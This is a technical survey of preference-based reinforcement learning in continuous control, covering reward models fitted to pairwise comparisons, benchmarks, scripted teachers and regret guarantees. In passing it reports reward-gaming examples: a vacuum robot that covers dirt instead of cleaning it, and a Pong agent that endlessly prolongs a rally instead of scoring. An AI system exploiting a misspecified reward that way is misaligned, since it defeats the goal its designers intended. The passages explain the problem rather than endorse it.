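# Preference-based reinforcement learning in continuous state and action spaces: difficulties, methods and unsolved problems

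## How agents learn continuous control from pairwise comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) methods train an agent, such as the software that controls a robot, from comparisons of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward, a formula that scores the agent's behaviour at each moment. In PbRL, a teacher (a person, a program or another AI model) picks the better of two short clips of behaviour, and the agent learns from many such choices. In continuous control tasks, states and actions are real-valued vectors. Typically, the states are joint angles and velocities from a physical or simulated robot, and the actions are motor torques.

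People use comparisons because reward functions are hard to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. It is unclear what function of the robot's sensors would capture the goal, but most people could tell a good attempt from a bad one. A reward function that captures the goal only roughly can also backfire. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera finds no dirt, so it may cover the dirt up. People could demonstrate the task instead, but they cannot easily control a body with many joints and a very nonhuman shape.

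### Reinforcement learning when states and actions are vectors

At each time step $t$ the agent receives a state $s_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$. The rule by which it chooses is the policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment then moves to a new state and, in ordinary reinforcement learning, hands back a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards counting for less:

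$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\,r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2) + \dots\big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. At 0.995, the value that Christiano and colleagues used for simulated robots, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 61% of an immediate one, while at 0.9 it counts for almost nothing. Many algorithms also train a critic, a network that estimates the future reward expected after taking an action in a given state, so that they can update the policy before an episode ends.

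On a small grid or in a simple game, an algorithm can keep a table with a value for every pair of state and action, and choose the action with the highest value in the current state. This does not work when states and actions are real-valued vectors, because a robot almost never returns to exactly the same state and cannot list every possible action. Dividing the space into a coarse grid does not help much. *V-Simba* (2026) reports that the tasks in one widely used collection range from 3 state dimensions and 1 action dimension to 223 and 38. If each of the 38 action dimensions had only three settings, the agent would have to choose among $3^{38}$ actions, more than $10^{18}$, at every step.

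An agent cannot try every action in a continuous space, so neural networks interpolate between the ones it has tried. The policy network takes in the state vector and usually outputs the centre and spread of a distribution over actions, and the critic estimates the value of actions the agent has never tried. Interpolation can go wrong, however. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) pointed out in *APRIL* that a small change in a policy network's weights can produce an arbitrarily large change in behaviour. Preference-based RL adds another network that has to interpolate, the reward model, which has much less data than the policy because each label takes a person a few seconds, whereas the agent can generate experience in a simulator unattended.

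### What came before 2017

Early methods avoided much of this difficulty by working on small problems. In APRIL, the agent performs a whole run, and the expert ranks it against the best run so far. The algorithm then fits a utility function to the rankings and searches for a policy with higher utility. The function is linear in hand-designed features, which measure the share of time a run spends in each cluster of sensor and motor readings. Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on mountain car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, and on a simulated cancer treatment with a continuous drug dose. After about 15 rankings, APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning, a method that starts from an expert's demonstration. The rankings came from a program rather than a human expert, and the policies had 37 and 397 parameters.

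Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, asked experts to compare short clips instead of whole runs, reasoning that clips are easier to judge. Their method learned all four small control tasks it was tested on. But the agents chose among a handful of discrete actions, and both clips in a pair had to start from the same state, which requires a simulator that can start from any state. Fürnkranz et al. (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used trial runs to rank the actions available in a state, which also requires a list of actions. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, learned policies with continuous actions without a model of the environment's dynamics, asking for one preference per round of ten runs.

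In their survey, Wirth and colleagues report that these methods usually needed only 5 to 40 preferences on the classic toy problems, but someone first had to supply good features or a compact space of policies. They also report that the deep-network approach of 2017 scales much further but needs many more preferences to do so. In effect, the additional labels replaced the prior knowledge that designers had supplied.

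### From labels to a reward

The 2017 algorithm works on segments, short runs of consecutive states and actions. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for two of them and $\hat r$ for the reward model, a network that assigns a number to each state and action. The link between rewards and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that the odds of preferring a segment grow exponentially with its advantage in summed reward:

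$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

If the model's rewards add up to 3 over the first segment and 2 over the second, the probability that the teacher prefers the first is $e^3/(e^3+e^2) = 1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. The Elo system in chess similarly uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

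Fitting the reward model is then ordinary supervised learning. Each label becomes a pair of weights $\mu$: (1, 0) if the teacher prefers the first segment, (0, 1) for the second, and (½, ½) for a tie. If the teacher cannot compare the clips, the algorithm throws the query away. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss over the set $\mathcal{D}$ of labelled pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu) \in \mathcal{D}} \Big( \mu(1) \log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2) \log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \Big)$$

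In the example, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ if the label favors the first segment. If it favors the second, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient update lowers the first sum and raises the second. The loss for a tie is 0.81, and would be smallest if the two sums were equal.

The formula depends only on the difference between the sums. Sums of 103 and 102 give the same 0.73, so the labels cannot determine the zero point of the reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalized the model's output to zero mean and a constant standard deviation before using it. In episodes of fixed length, adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change which policy is best. It could if episodes could end early, because a positive constant would then favour behaviour that prolongs the episode.

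They also changed the formula to assume a 10% chance that an answer is random, because people sometimes choose wrongly even when one clip is plainly better. A predicted probability of 0.73 becomes 0.71, and no prediction can rise above 0.95. This keeps a single mistaken answer from dominating the loss.

### Act, query, refit

Three processes run side by side. In the first, the policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to maximize predicted reward. The second selects pairs of segments from the policy's latest behaviour and sends them to the teacher as clips. The third refits the reward model to all the labels collected so far and returns the updated model to the first process.

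The reward therefore keeps changing while the policy trains, so the team chose trust region policy optimization, which limits how far each update can move the policy and learns only from recent experience. PEBBLE, a later system, reuses old experience and recomputes its rewards each time the reward model is refitted. The reward model for the robot tasks was small by present standards. It averaged three networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units and trained on a different resampling of the labels. Clips lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 time steps. A quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy at the start. The rate of queries then fell, halving by two million time steps, so that some comparisons remained for behaviour the agent had not yet discovered.

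Christiano and colleagues tested this on eight simulated robot tasks in the physics engine MuJoCo, including a one-legged hopper, a walker, a two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged ant. For each task, they compared three sources of guidance. The first was the true reward, computed by the benchmark's formula. The second was a scripted teacher, a program that answers each query by choosing the clip with the higher total true reward. The third was people, mostly contractors who took 3 to 5 seconds per query.

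With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, though training was less stable. With 1,400 scripted labels, they slightly outperformed them. The researchers suspect the learned reward was better shaped, meaning it gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward later. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, except on the ant task, where they were clearly better. This was apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips where the robot stood upright.

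The same algorithm then learned behaviors that had no existing reward function. The hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 queries, which took less than an hour of a person's time, and the cheetah learned to run on one leg from 800 queries. The researchers supplied these labels themselves and judged the resulting behavior by watching it.

These results are still strong evidence that the method can work, but weaker evidence of how well people can teach. Each human-taught learning curve comes from a single run, compared with five for the scripted teacher, and a member of the team labelled two of the eight tasks. The instructions also left raters little to judge. For the hopper, they were told to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further right, and to break near-ties by its height. A rater following that rule does by eye roughly what the scripted teacher does. The true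 rewards were also simple. They were all quadratic functions of the inputs, and the team had removed the usual penalty on large torques because viewers cannot see torque.

The team also changed how episodes end. In the standard versions of the tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, which reveals part of the goal even to an agent that receives no reward. The team replaced these early endings with a penalty in the true reward, and the agent had to learn about the penalty from labels, like everything else.

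### Which parts of the algorithm mattered

To find out which components the result depended on, the team removed them one at a time and retrained on the MuJoCo tasks with 700 scripted labels. Shrinking the segments to a single time step made performance much worse, and matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons. For human raters, longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. Raters needed some time to understand even a short clip, and beyond that point their time rose roughly in line with clip length. The team chose the shortest clips at which rating time began to rise this way.

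Gathering all the labels at the start of training, instead of throughout, also worked badly. The policy drifts into behaviour that no early clip contained, so the reward model has little data for judging it. The model then captures only part of the true reward, and maximising that part can produce very odd behaviour. In the clearest example, from the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly.

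In another variant, the scripted teacher gave the actual summed reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number. Comparisons worked much better on the continuous control tasks, even though a score carries more information than a choice between two clips. This is probably because the size of rewards varies a great deal in these tasks, which makes regression difficult, and comparisons mostly avoid that problem. On Atari games, where the team clipped rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. People found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

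### Test suites, scripted teachers and scores

Later work mostly uses three public collections of tasks. *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) introduced a set of simulated bodies, such as a walker and a quadruped, with a uniform structure. According to *dm_control* (2020), nearly all of the suite's rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step and episodes run for exactly 1,000 steps, so returns fall between 0 and 1,000. The tasks have no terminal states, so PbRL researchers don't need the fix that the falling robots required in 2017.

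*Meta-World* (2019) supplies 50 manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, all for one simulated robot arm. Each action consists of four numbers, which *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as the gripper's change of position in three dimensions and the torque on its fingers. The benchmark was designed for agents that learn many tasks at once, and *Meta-World+* (2025) still scores such agents by their mean success rate. PbRL studies more often use single tasks from it.

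The third collection, *D4RL* (2020), contains recorded behaviour for agents that must learn without any new experience. Its sources range from random policies to experts, and its tasks include mazes, a robot hand and a kitchen. D4RL remains the default for this kind of learning, according to *Minari* (2026). The Minari project has regenerated the data because nobody maintains the original software any more. The new data differ from the old, so scores from the two versions are only roughly comparable.

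All three collections come with a true reward, which makes the scripted teacher possible. This teacher is immediate and free, and the experimenter can score the finished agent on the true reward, which the agent never received. But the teacher is unrealistically good, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduces one with adjustable faults. A parameter $\beta$ multiplies the summed rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. The teacher picks at random when $\beta$ is zero and approaches always picking the clip with the larger sum as $\beta$ grows. If the sums are 3 and 2, a teacher with $\beta = 1$ picks the first clip 73% of the time. Other settings make the teacher declare near-ties equal, skip pairs in which neither clip is good, give more weight to the end of a clip, or answer wrongly one time in ten.

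Scripted teachers differ from human ones even when they are programmed to make mistakes. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) includes tests with both scripted and human labels, and one of the competing methods did much worse with the scripted ones. Algorithms may therefore rank differently under scripted and human teachers.

For scoring, Lee and colleagues proposed the normalised return:

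$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average true return of the PbRL agent}}{\text{average return of an agent trained on the true reward}}$$

A value of 1 means the agent does as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, not that it behaves perfectly. Values above 1 are possible, as the results with 1,400 labels showed. On Meta-World tasks they measured the success rate instead. Normalised return is easy to confuse with D4RL's normalised score, which *Value Memory Graph* (2022) defines as 100 × (score − random score) / (expert score − random score). If a random policy earns 100 on a task, an agent with the true reward earns 800 and a PbRL agent earns 450, the PbRL agent's normalised return is 0.56. Its D4RL score is 50 if the 800 also serves as the expert score. The random policy itself gets a normalised return of 0.125 but a D4RL score of 0, so normalised return makes weak agents look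 somewhat better.

With these tools, Lee and colleagues tested two PbRL algorithms, one of them an updated form of the 2017 method, on two walking tasks and two tasks for the robot arm. Both algorithms were fairly efficient when the labels were correct, but both often did poorly when some were wrong. The tasks were favorable to learning, because the agents received direct readings of the robot's joints instead of camera images and the rewards changed at every step. These results show that PbRL can work in continuous control, but also that the 2017 experiments did not settle how well it works. It is still unclear under which conditions an agent that learns from comparisons does worse than one that learns from the true reward.

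## How much one comparison reveals about the reward

An agent that learns from comparisons receives one answer about two whole segments, whereas an agent with the true reward receives a number for every step. In the 2017 robot experiments, the two segments together contained 30 to 120 steps. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the answer is often a single bit, concerns only the difference between two runs, and gives no explicit information about the actions within them. The learner has to work out which steps led to the answer, which is called credit assignment.

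### Many rewards fit the same labels

For a segment of two steps, one reward model might give the steps rewards of 1 and 0, another 0.5 and 0.5, and a third 0 and 1. The rewards sum to 1 in each case. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the sums, so the way a model splits the reward between these two steps doesn't change the predicted probability for any comparison that involves the segment, and such comparisons provide no basis for choosing among the three splits during training.

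The choice of model matters once the agent can do one step without the other. For example, if a robot arm first touches a drawer handle and then pulls it, the first model gives it all the reward for touching and none for pulling. Discounting also matters, though more subtly, because the formula adds up undiscounted rewards while the agent maximises a discounted return. At a discount factor of 0.995, a reward at the end of a 60-step segment counts for about 74% of the same reward at the start, so two models that fit the labels equally well can rank policies differently.

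Other comparisons can resolve the ambiguity if they contain one step without the other. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Novoseller and colleagues describe each run by a vector $x$ that counts how often it visits each pair of state and action, and collect the unknown rewards in a vector $r$. The label then depends only on $r \cdot (x_2 - x_1)$, so each comparison gives the learner information about $r$ only along the direction $x_2 - x_1$. If touching and pulling always occur equally often, the labels determine only the sum of their rewards. This is harmless until the policy starts to do one without the other.

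In continuous control, exact states almost never recur, so separating the rewards of individual steps depends on the reward network giving similar steps similar rewards. How well this works depends on the network and the data. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, state that preference labels cannot guarantee a reward model that is accurate at each step. Their proofs instead bound the error in the difference between two runs' total rewards.

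Labels on segments of equal length also do not determine the reward's zero point, which matters when the agent's behaviour affects when an episode ends. Suppose the true reward is −1 per step until the robot reaches a goal, which ends the episode. Reaching the goal in 50 steps gives a return of −50, and wandering for 1,000 steps gives −1,000. Adding 2 to the reward at every step changes these returns to +50 and +1,000. The new reward fits every equal-length comparison as well as the old one, but the best policy is now to stay away from the goal.

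Christiano and colleagues normalised the learned reward to zero mean, which sets the constant by convention rather than from evidence about the task. In the example, this would turn −1 at every step into 0 at every step, and the agent would get the same return whether or not it arrived. Comparing segments of different lengths would help, because the constant would no longer cancel, but the teacher would have to judge whether 100 steps of one behaviour are better than 50 of another. If the teacher never errs, the comparisons don't determine the scale of the reward either, because doubling every reward changes none of the answers. With a Bradley–Terry teacher, the frequency of mistakes reveals the scale.

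### Near-ties and lopsided pairs

If the summed rewards of two segments differ by 0.1, a Bradley–Terry teacher prefers the better one with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.1}) \approx 0.525$. If the teacher could judge the same pair $n$ times independently, the share of answers favouring the better segment would have a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. The 95% margin of error would shrink to 0.025, the distance between 0.525 and chance, after about 1,500 answers, but an experimenter with that many answers would still miss the difference about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 3,100 answers. The number needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so with a gap of 1, about 18 answers are enough for the 95% margin of error to equal the distance from chance. For comparison, the agents of 2017 had 700 labels for an entire task.

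Near-ties are common in continuous control because similar actions usually produce similar motion. Two torques that differ by 1% move a leg in almost the same way, and two clips from the same well-trained policy can be hard to tell apart. In a grid world, a different move usually puts the agent in a different cell.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes this problem in work that uses comparisons to learn a model of an environment's dynamics rather than a reward. A scripted oracle indicated which of two predicted transitions was closer to the truth. In grid puzzles, the two predictions often land on different tiles, so the better one is obvious. In continuous environments, both predictions come from the same Gaussian and cluster near its mean. The paper reports that this produces more near-tied comparisons and less informative gradient updates.

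They tested two continuous problems: mountain car, with two state dimensions, and Acrobot, a two-link pendulum with six. On Acrobot, the preference-trained model had an error of about 15.7, compared with 15.6 for a model trained directly on recorded transitions. On mountain car, its error was about four times that of the directly trained model, but both errors were tiny. Coming this close took many labels. The protocol, which they carried over from the grid puzzles, compared up to a million labels with 1,000 recorded transitions. With 100,000 labels, neither of the two query strategies they tried reached errors as low as those on the grid puzzles. The near-tie explanation is plausible, but they did not count near-ties or vary their number. Both problems also had only three discrete actions, so the experiment tested continuous states but not continuous actions. In a separate test on grid puzzles,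 it made little difference whether training discarded exact ties or included them as equal.

Errors on near-ties matter, even though choosing the worse of two segments worth almost the same loses little in a single choice. A policy improves through many small changes to its actions, and the direction of each change depends on these small differences in worth. Learning from many pairs together can make this easier. If 1,500 different pairs each contain one clip in which the robot runs slightly faster, they can teach the reward model that speed is good about as well as 1,500 answers about one pair, but only if the model generalises from one pair to the next.

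A scripted teacher that makes no errors picks the clip with the higher true reward whether the gap is 10 or 0.0001. For a near-tie, one answer from it therefore identifies the better clip, which would take thousands of answers from a Bradley–Terry teacher. Results with an error-free teacher are poor evidence of how many queries near-ties waste when a person cannot see the difference.

Unlike a near-tie, a lopsided pair usually shows which segment is better, but it reveals little about the size of the gap. The teacher prefers the better segment 99.3% of the time at a gap of 5 and 99.995% of the time at a gap of 10, so a few hundred answers would hardly distinguish the two gaps. The slope of the logistic curve, which measures how strongly the answers respond to a change in the gap, falls from 0.25 at a gap of zero to 0.0066 at 5 and 0.000045 at 10.

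### Why dimension matters

HalfCheetah, the two-legged running robot in the MuJoCo experiments, has 17 state dimensions and 6 action dimensions. Dividing each of these 23 dimensions into ten intervals gives $10^{23}$ cells. A thousand labels on pairs of 60-step clips cover at most 120,000 combinations of state and action, or about one cell in $10^{18}$. If the reward in each cell were independent of the rewards in neighbouring cells, no feasible number of labels would cover more than a tiny fraction of the reward function.

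Learning from comparisons therefore depends on structure in the reward. The 2017 tasks were highly structured because their true rewards were quadratic functions of the inputs. A quadratic function of 23 variables has 300 coefficients: one constant, 23 for the variables themselves and 276 for their squares and products. Labels cannot determine the constant, so 299 unknowns remain, and 700 labels are not as few as they seemed. In HalfCheetah most of these coefficients hardly matter, because the reward is mainly the robot's forward speed. The reward network had no built-in assumption that the function was quadratic, but simple smooth functions are relatively easy for networks to learn.

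The number of labels a task needs therefore depends on how complicated the reward is as a function of the model's inputs, and the number of joints is a poor guide to it. A robot with many joints and a reward for speed may need fewer labels than a simple gripper that has to make contact at one particular angle. The gripper's labels give no information about the right angle until some clip comes close to it.

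### What the theorems guarantee

Theorists measure these algorithms by their regret. In each round, the agent runs one or two policies, and its regret grows by the amount their expected return falls short of the best policy's. If total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $K$, the average shortfall per round goes to zero. If it grows like $\sqrt{K}$, halving the average shortfall takes four times as many rounds.

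Novoseller and colleagues gave the first such guarantee for preferences. Their algorithm, Dueling Posterior Sampling, maintains one probability distribution over the environment's dynamics and another over its rewards. Each round, it samples dynamics and rewards from these distributions and computes the best policy for that sample, then does the same for a second policy. It runs both policies, obtains a preference between the two runs and updates the distributions. The guarantee applies only in the limit of many rounds. It also assumes that the sets of states and actions are finite, and that the teacher's probability of preferring a run rises linearly with the reward gap. With one unknown reward for each state-action pair, HalfCheetah on the coarse grid would have $10^{23}$ unknowns.

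Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, removed the dependence on the number of states. Their algorithm, PbOP, assumes that the true dynamics and the true preference function belong to known classes of functions. Its bound depends on how complicated these classes are, as measured by their eluder dimension and covering number. The eluder dimension is roughly the length of the longest series of inputs in which, at each input, two functions in the class can disagree despite nearly agreeing on all the earlier ones. The covering number is the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class. For linear functions of $d$ features, the eluder dimension is about $d$, and Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better than theirs. With a logistic curve, their bound on the eluder dimension also contains the squared ratio between the curve's steepest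 and flattest slopes, so lopsided pairs raise the bound here too. They do not work out the case of neural networks.

PbOP is only a theoretical algorithm, and Chen and colleagues themselves call it computationally inefficient. In every round, it has to find all the policies that no other policy clearly beats, among policies that may depend on the whole history. Even if we count only deterministic policies that depend on the current state and time step, a problem with ten states, two actions and 20 steps has $2^{200}$ of them.

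Wu and Sun avoid this search by adding random noise. Their algorithm fits a reward to the labels, then perturbs it with Gaussian noise that is larger in directions the comparisons have left uncertain, so the agent tries behaviour that might turn out to be good. Because the perturbed reward still assigns a number to each step, ordinary dynamic programming can find the best policy for it. The agent pairs a run of this policy with one from the previous round's policy, and asks the teacher to compare them only when plausible rewards differ on the pair by more than a threshold $\varepsilon$. A lower threshold means less regret and more queries. If regret grows like $K^{3/4}$, for instance, the number of queries grows like $K^{1/2}$, and no algorithm can improve how this trade-off depends on $K$.

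The running time is polynomial if the number of actions is finite, but the guarantee assumes a linear MDP, in which the reward and the probabilities of the next state are both linear in $d$ known features of the current state and action. States may be continuous, but every distribution over next states must be a linear combination of the same $d$ components. A deterministic simulator with infinitely many possible next states, such as MuJoCo, violates this assumption for any finite $d$, because each next state would need its own component. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover the benchmark robots, even with a discrete set of torques.

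*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) analyses the effect of segment length when the teacher judges one segment at a time instead of comparing two. The teacher gives each segment a thumbs up or down, and the probability of a thumbs up is a logistic function of the segment's summed reward. For episodes of $H$ steps divided into $m$ equal segments, with rewards between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, Du and colleagues prove that regret contains a factor of about $\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)$ and that no algorithm can avoid it. With 100 steps and $r_{\max}=1$, the factor is about $5 \times 10^{21}$ for one segment per episode but 148 for ten. The summed reward of a long segment can be so large that the logistic curve is nearly flat, and the teacher's verdict then barely depends on whether individual actions were good or bad.

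If the teacher instead reported the sum of rewards itself, dividing the episode into more segments would barely help. In these models, the exponential growth in the data needed therefore comes from reducing the sum to a yes or no, and spreading credit over the steps adds comparatively little. Deep networks may behave differently. Christiano and colleagues found that theirs learned continuous control better from comparisons than from sums. Comparing two similar segments also has an advantage over judging one alone, because whatever the segments have in common cancels out and the difference stays in the steep part of the curve.

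*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to linear MDPs with continuous states and finitely many actions. The feature dimension $d$ replaces the number of states, but the exponential factor remains. Even when the algorithm could choose where to cut episodes, segments of equal length gave the best guarantee.

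These results seem to favour the shortest possible segments, whereas in the 2017 experiments segments of a single step did much worse. One reason may be that the theory counts episodes and not labels. Ten segments per episode mean ten verdicts for the price of one. If $N$ is the total number of labels and $L = H/m$ the length of a segment, the lower bound of Liu and colleagues implies an average shortfall per episode proportional to

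$$\frac{e^{L r_{\max}/2}}{L} \cdot \frac{dH}{\sqrt{N}}$$

For a fixed number of labels, this is smallest at $L = 2/r_{\max}$, which is two steps if rewards reach 1 and 20 steps if they reach 0.1. The calculation concerns a worst case and single verdicts, so the numbers do not carry over to real clips. It does show how an intermediate length can be best, and methods without a reward model face the same trade-off.

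PROSTO, introduced by Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, is the most general of the algorithms with a polynomial running time. They note that a linear MDP may need a feature dimension that grows with the size of the state space, which would bring back the original problem. PROSTO instead assumes that the reward and the transition probabilities are smooth functions of state and action. The smoothness parameter $\nu$ is larger for functions that can be differentiated more times, and $d$ is now the total number of state and action dimensions. In each round, the teacher compares two whole episodes under the Bradley–Terry model. Like Wu and Sun's algorithm, PROSTO fits a reward, perturbs it at random and plans with the result.

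The table lists the bounds without logarithmic factors. Here $\kappa$ is the reciprocal of the logistic curve's smallest slope over the possible reward gaps, $B$ limits the size of the reward's coefficients, and $b = 2\nu/d + 1$. For segment feedback, the table shows lower bounds, which hold for every algorithm.

| Source | Assumptions | Regret after $K$ rounds | Can it be run? |
|---|---|---|---|
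| Novoseller and colleagues | Finite states and actions, linear link | Average goes to zero in the limit | Yes, on small finite problems |
| Chen and colleagues | Function classes with eluder dimensions $d_P, d_T$ and covering numbers $N_P, N_T$ | At most $\sqrt{d_P H K \log N_P} + \sqrt{d_T K \log N_T}$ | No |
| Wu and Sun | Linear MDP, finite actions; $g = \sqrt{\kappa + B^2}$ | At most $\varepsilon K\sqrt{d} + \sqrt{K}\,d^3H^{5/2}g + d^{17/2}H^{11/2}g^3$ | Yes, in polynomial time |
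| Du and colleagues | $S$ states, $A$ actions, one verdict per segment | At least about $e^{Hr_{\max}/2m}\sqrt{SAmK}$ | Yes; their algorithm's upper bound is cubic in $S$ and $A$ |
| Liu and colleagues | Linear MDP, finite actions, one verdict per segment | At least $e^{Hr_{\max}/2m}\,d\sqrt{mK}$ | Yes, in polynomial time |
| Pavlovic and colleagues | Smooth reward and transitions | At most $\kappa H^{5/2} K^{1-(b-1)^2/(2b(b+1))}$, plus a term that grows more slowly in $K$ | Yes in principle, in time $K^{6d/\min(\nu,1)}$ |

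These formulas give impractically large numbers. For PROSTO with $\nu = 2.5$, halving the bound on the average regret takes about 130 times as many rounds in three dimensions and more than $10^{34}$ times as many in HalfCheetah's 23 dimensions. Pavlovic and colleagues tested PROSTO on an artificial problem with two state dimensions and one action dimension, where the average regret fell towards zero and stayed within the bound. For a problem of this size, the procedure in the proof has a running time of order $K^{18}$, or $10^{36}$ operations for 100 rounds, so the simulation presumably used a faster one.

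The constant $\kappa$ is also a problem because it can be very large. For comparisons of whole $H$-step episodes with rewards between 0 and 1, it equals $2 + e^H + e^{-H}$. A DeepMind Control Suite episode has 1,000 steps, which makes $\kappa$ about $10^{434}$. Comparing 50-step segments instead would reduce it to about $5 \times 10^{21}$. Wu and Sun's bound on the number of queries also contains $d^4$. A quadratic function in 23 variables has 300 terms, so $d^4$ is about 8 billion.

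These guarantees hold for the worst environment that satisfies the assumptions, and most of them are probably loose. Wu and Sun say this about their bound's dependence on $d$, and Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether their bound can be improved. The $\kappa$ terms allow for pairs in which one run gets the maximum reward at every step and the other gets nothing, which hardly ever happens. So the theorems do not show that preference learning must fail in 23 dimensions. They also do not explain why 700 labels were enough in 2017, because none of them describes a neural network trained by gradient descent on a simulated robot.

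### When a best policy exists

Regret compares the agent with a best policy, but there may be no best policy under a teacher's preferences. If a teacher prefers running to hopping, hopping to crawling, and crawling to running, none of the three is best. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that some policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. In this example, a policy that chooses among the three gaits at random could meet that condition, if each gait beats the next equally often.

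The policy that wins most often may not have the highest expected return. Suppose policy A always earns a return of 1, while policy B earns 10 in 30% of runs and 0 in the rest. B's average return is 3, yet a Bradley–Terry teacher who compares single runs prefers A about 51% of the time. A is therefore the better policy under PbOP's criterion, while an agent that fits a reward and maximises it would aim for B. Researchers who prove guarantees for PbRL have to choose between these two criteria.

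Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, ask what preferences must be like for a best policy to exist, without assuming a reward. They consider preferences between probability distributions over whole runs, since a policy produces a distribution and not a single run. A classic theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern gives the exact conditions under which some reward expresses such preferences:

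- The teacher can rank any two distributions, and the rankings contain no cycles.
- Mixing two distributions with a third, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two is better.
- If B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

The reward in this theorem may depend on the entire history of a run. PbRL usually makes the stronger assumption that the reward depends only on the current state and action. If a teacher dislikes a robot repeating the same movement, for example, the reward has to depend on what the robot did earlier, so it can't be a function of only the current joint angles and torques.

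A best policy can exist under weaker conditions. The third condition is unnecessary, and mixing may turn a preference into a tie as long as it never reverses one. In a finite problem, the agent can then plan backwards from the last step, choosing an action at each point that leads to a most preferred distribution. This produces a best policy because improving a later choice never makes the earlier part of the plan worse.

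Colaço Carr and colleagues illustrate this with unacceptable risk. If a robot arm must not hit anyone, any policy with a chance of hitting someone ranks below every policy without one, and among the risky policies only the size of that chance matters. A best policy exists, but no reward can represent these preferences, because under expected reward a gain elsewhere can always outweigh a small enough risk. A reward model trained on labels from a teacher with these preferences can only approximate the rule, for instance with a large penalty for collisions.

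They prove their results for finite sets of observations and actions and leave infinite sets for later work. With continuous actions, there may be no best policy even when a reward exists. For example, if the reward rises with torque up to a limit but drops to zero at the limit, every torque below the limit is worse than one slightly closer to it. Policies can still get arbitrarily close to the least upper bound on return, so the lack of a best policy matters more for stating theorems than for controlling a robot.

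## Choosing which clips to compare and saving labels

At the start of training, almost any pair of clips makes a poor query. Random torques mostly make a legged robot twitch or fall over, so two clips from an untrained policy are usually nearly tied, and comparing them provides little information about walking. Lee and colleagues note that an untrained agent visits few states and does nothing coherent, so the teacher can convey little. In the 2017 experiments, clips from the untrained policy used up 175 of the 700 labels. PEBBLE avoids some of this waste by first training the agent, without any labels, to visit as many different states as it can.

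Later in training, the agent has recorded hundreds of thousands of steps, and the algorithm has to select which few pairs of clips to show a teacher.

### What an ideal query would be worth

In principle, the best query has the highest expected value of information, meaning that its answer is expected to improve the agent's choice of policy the most. Suppose policy A is worth 5, while policy B is equally likely to be worth 2 or 10. Without more information, the agent should choose B, which is worth 6 on average. If a query revealed B's value, the agent would choose A if B were worth 2 and B if it were worth 10, for an average of 7.5, so the query is worth 1.5. Now suppose policy C is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. The answer to a query about C is just as uncertain, but the query is worth nothing because the agent would not choose C in either case.

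For a query $q$ with answer $y$, and labels $\mathcal{D}$ collected so far, the value is

$$V(q) = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi) \mid \mathcal{D}, q, y\big]\Big] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi) \mid \mathcal{D}\big]$$

where $J(\pi)$ is again the expected return, and the inner expectations average over all the reward functions that the labels leave plausible.

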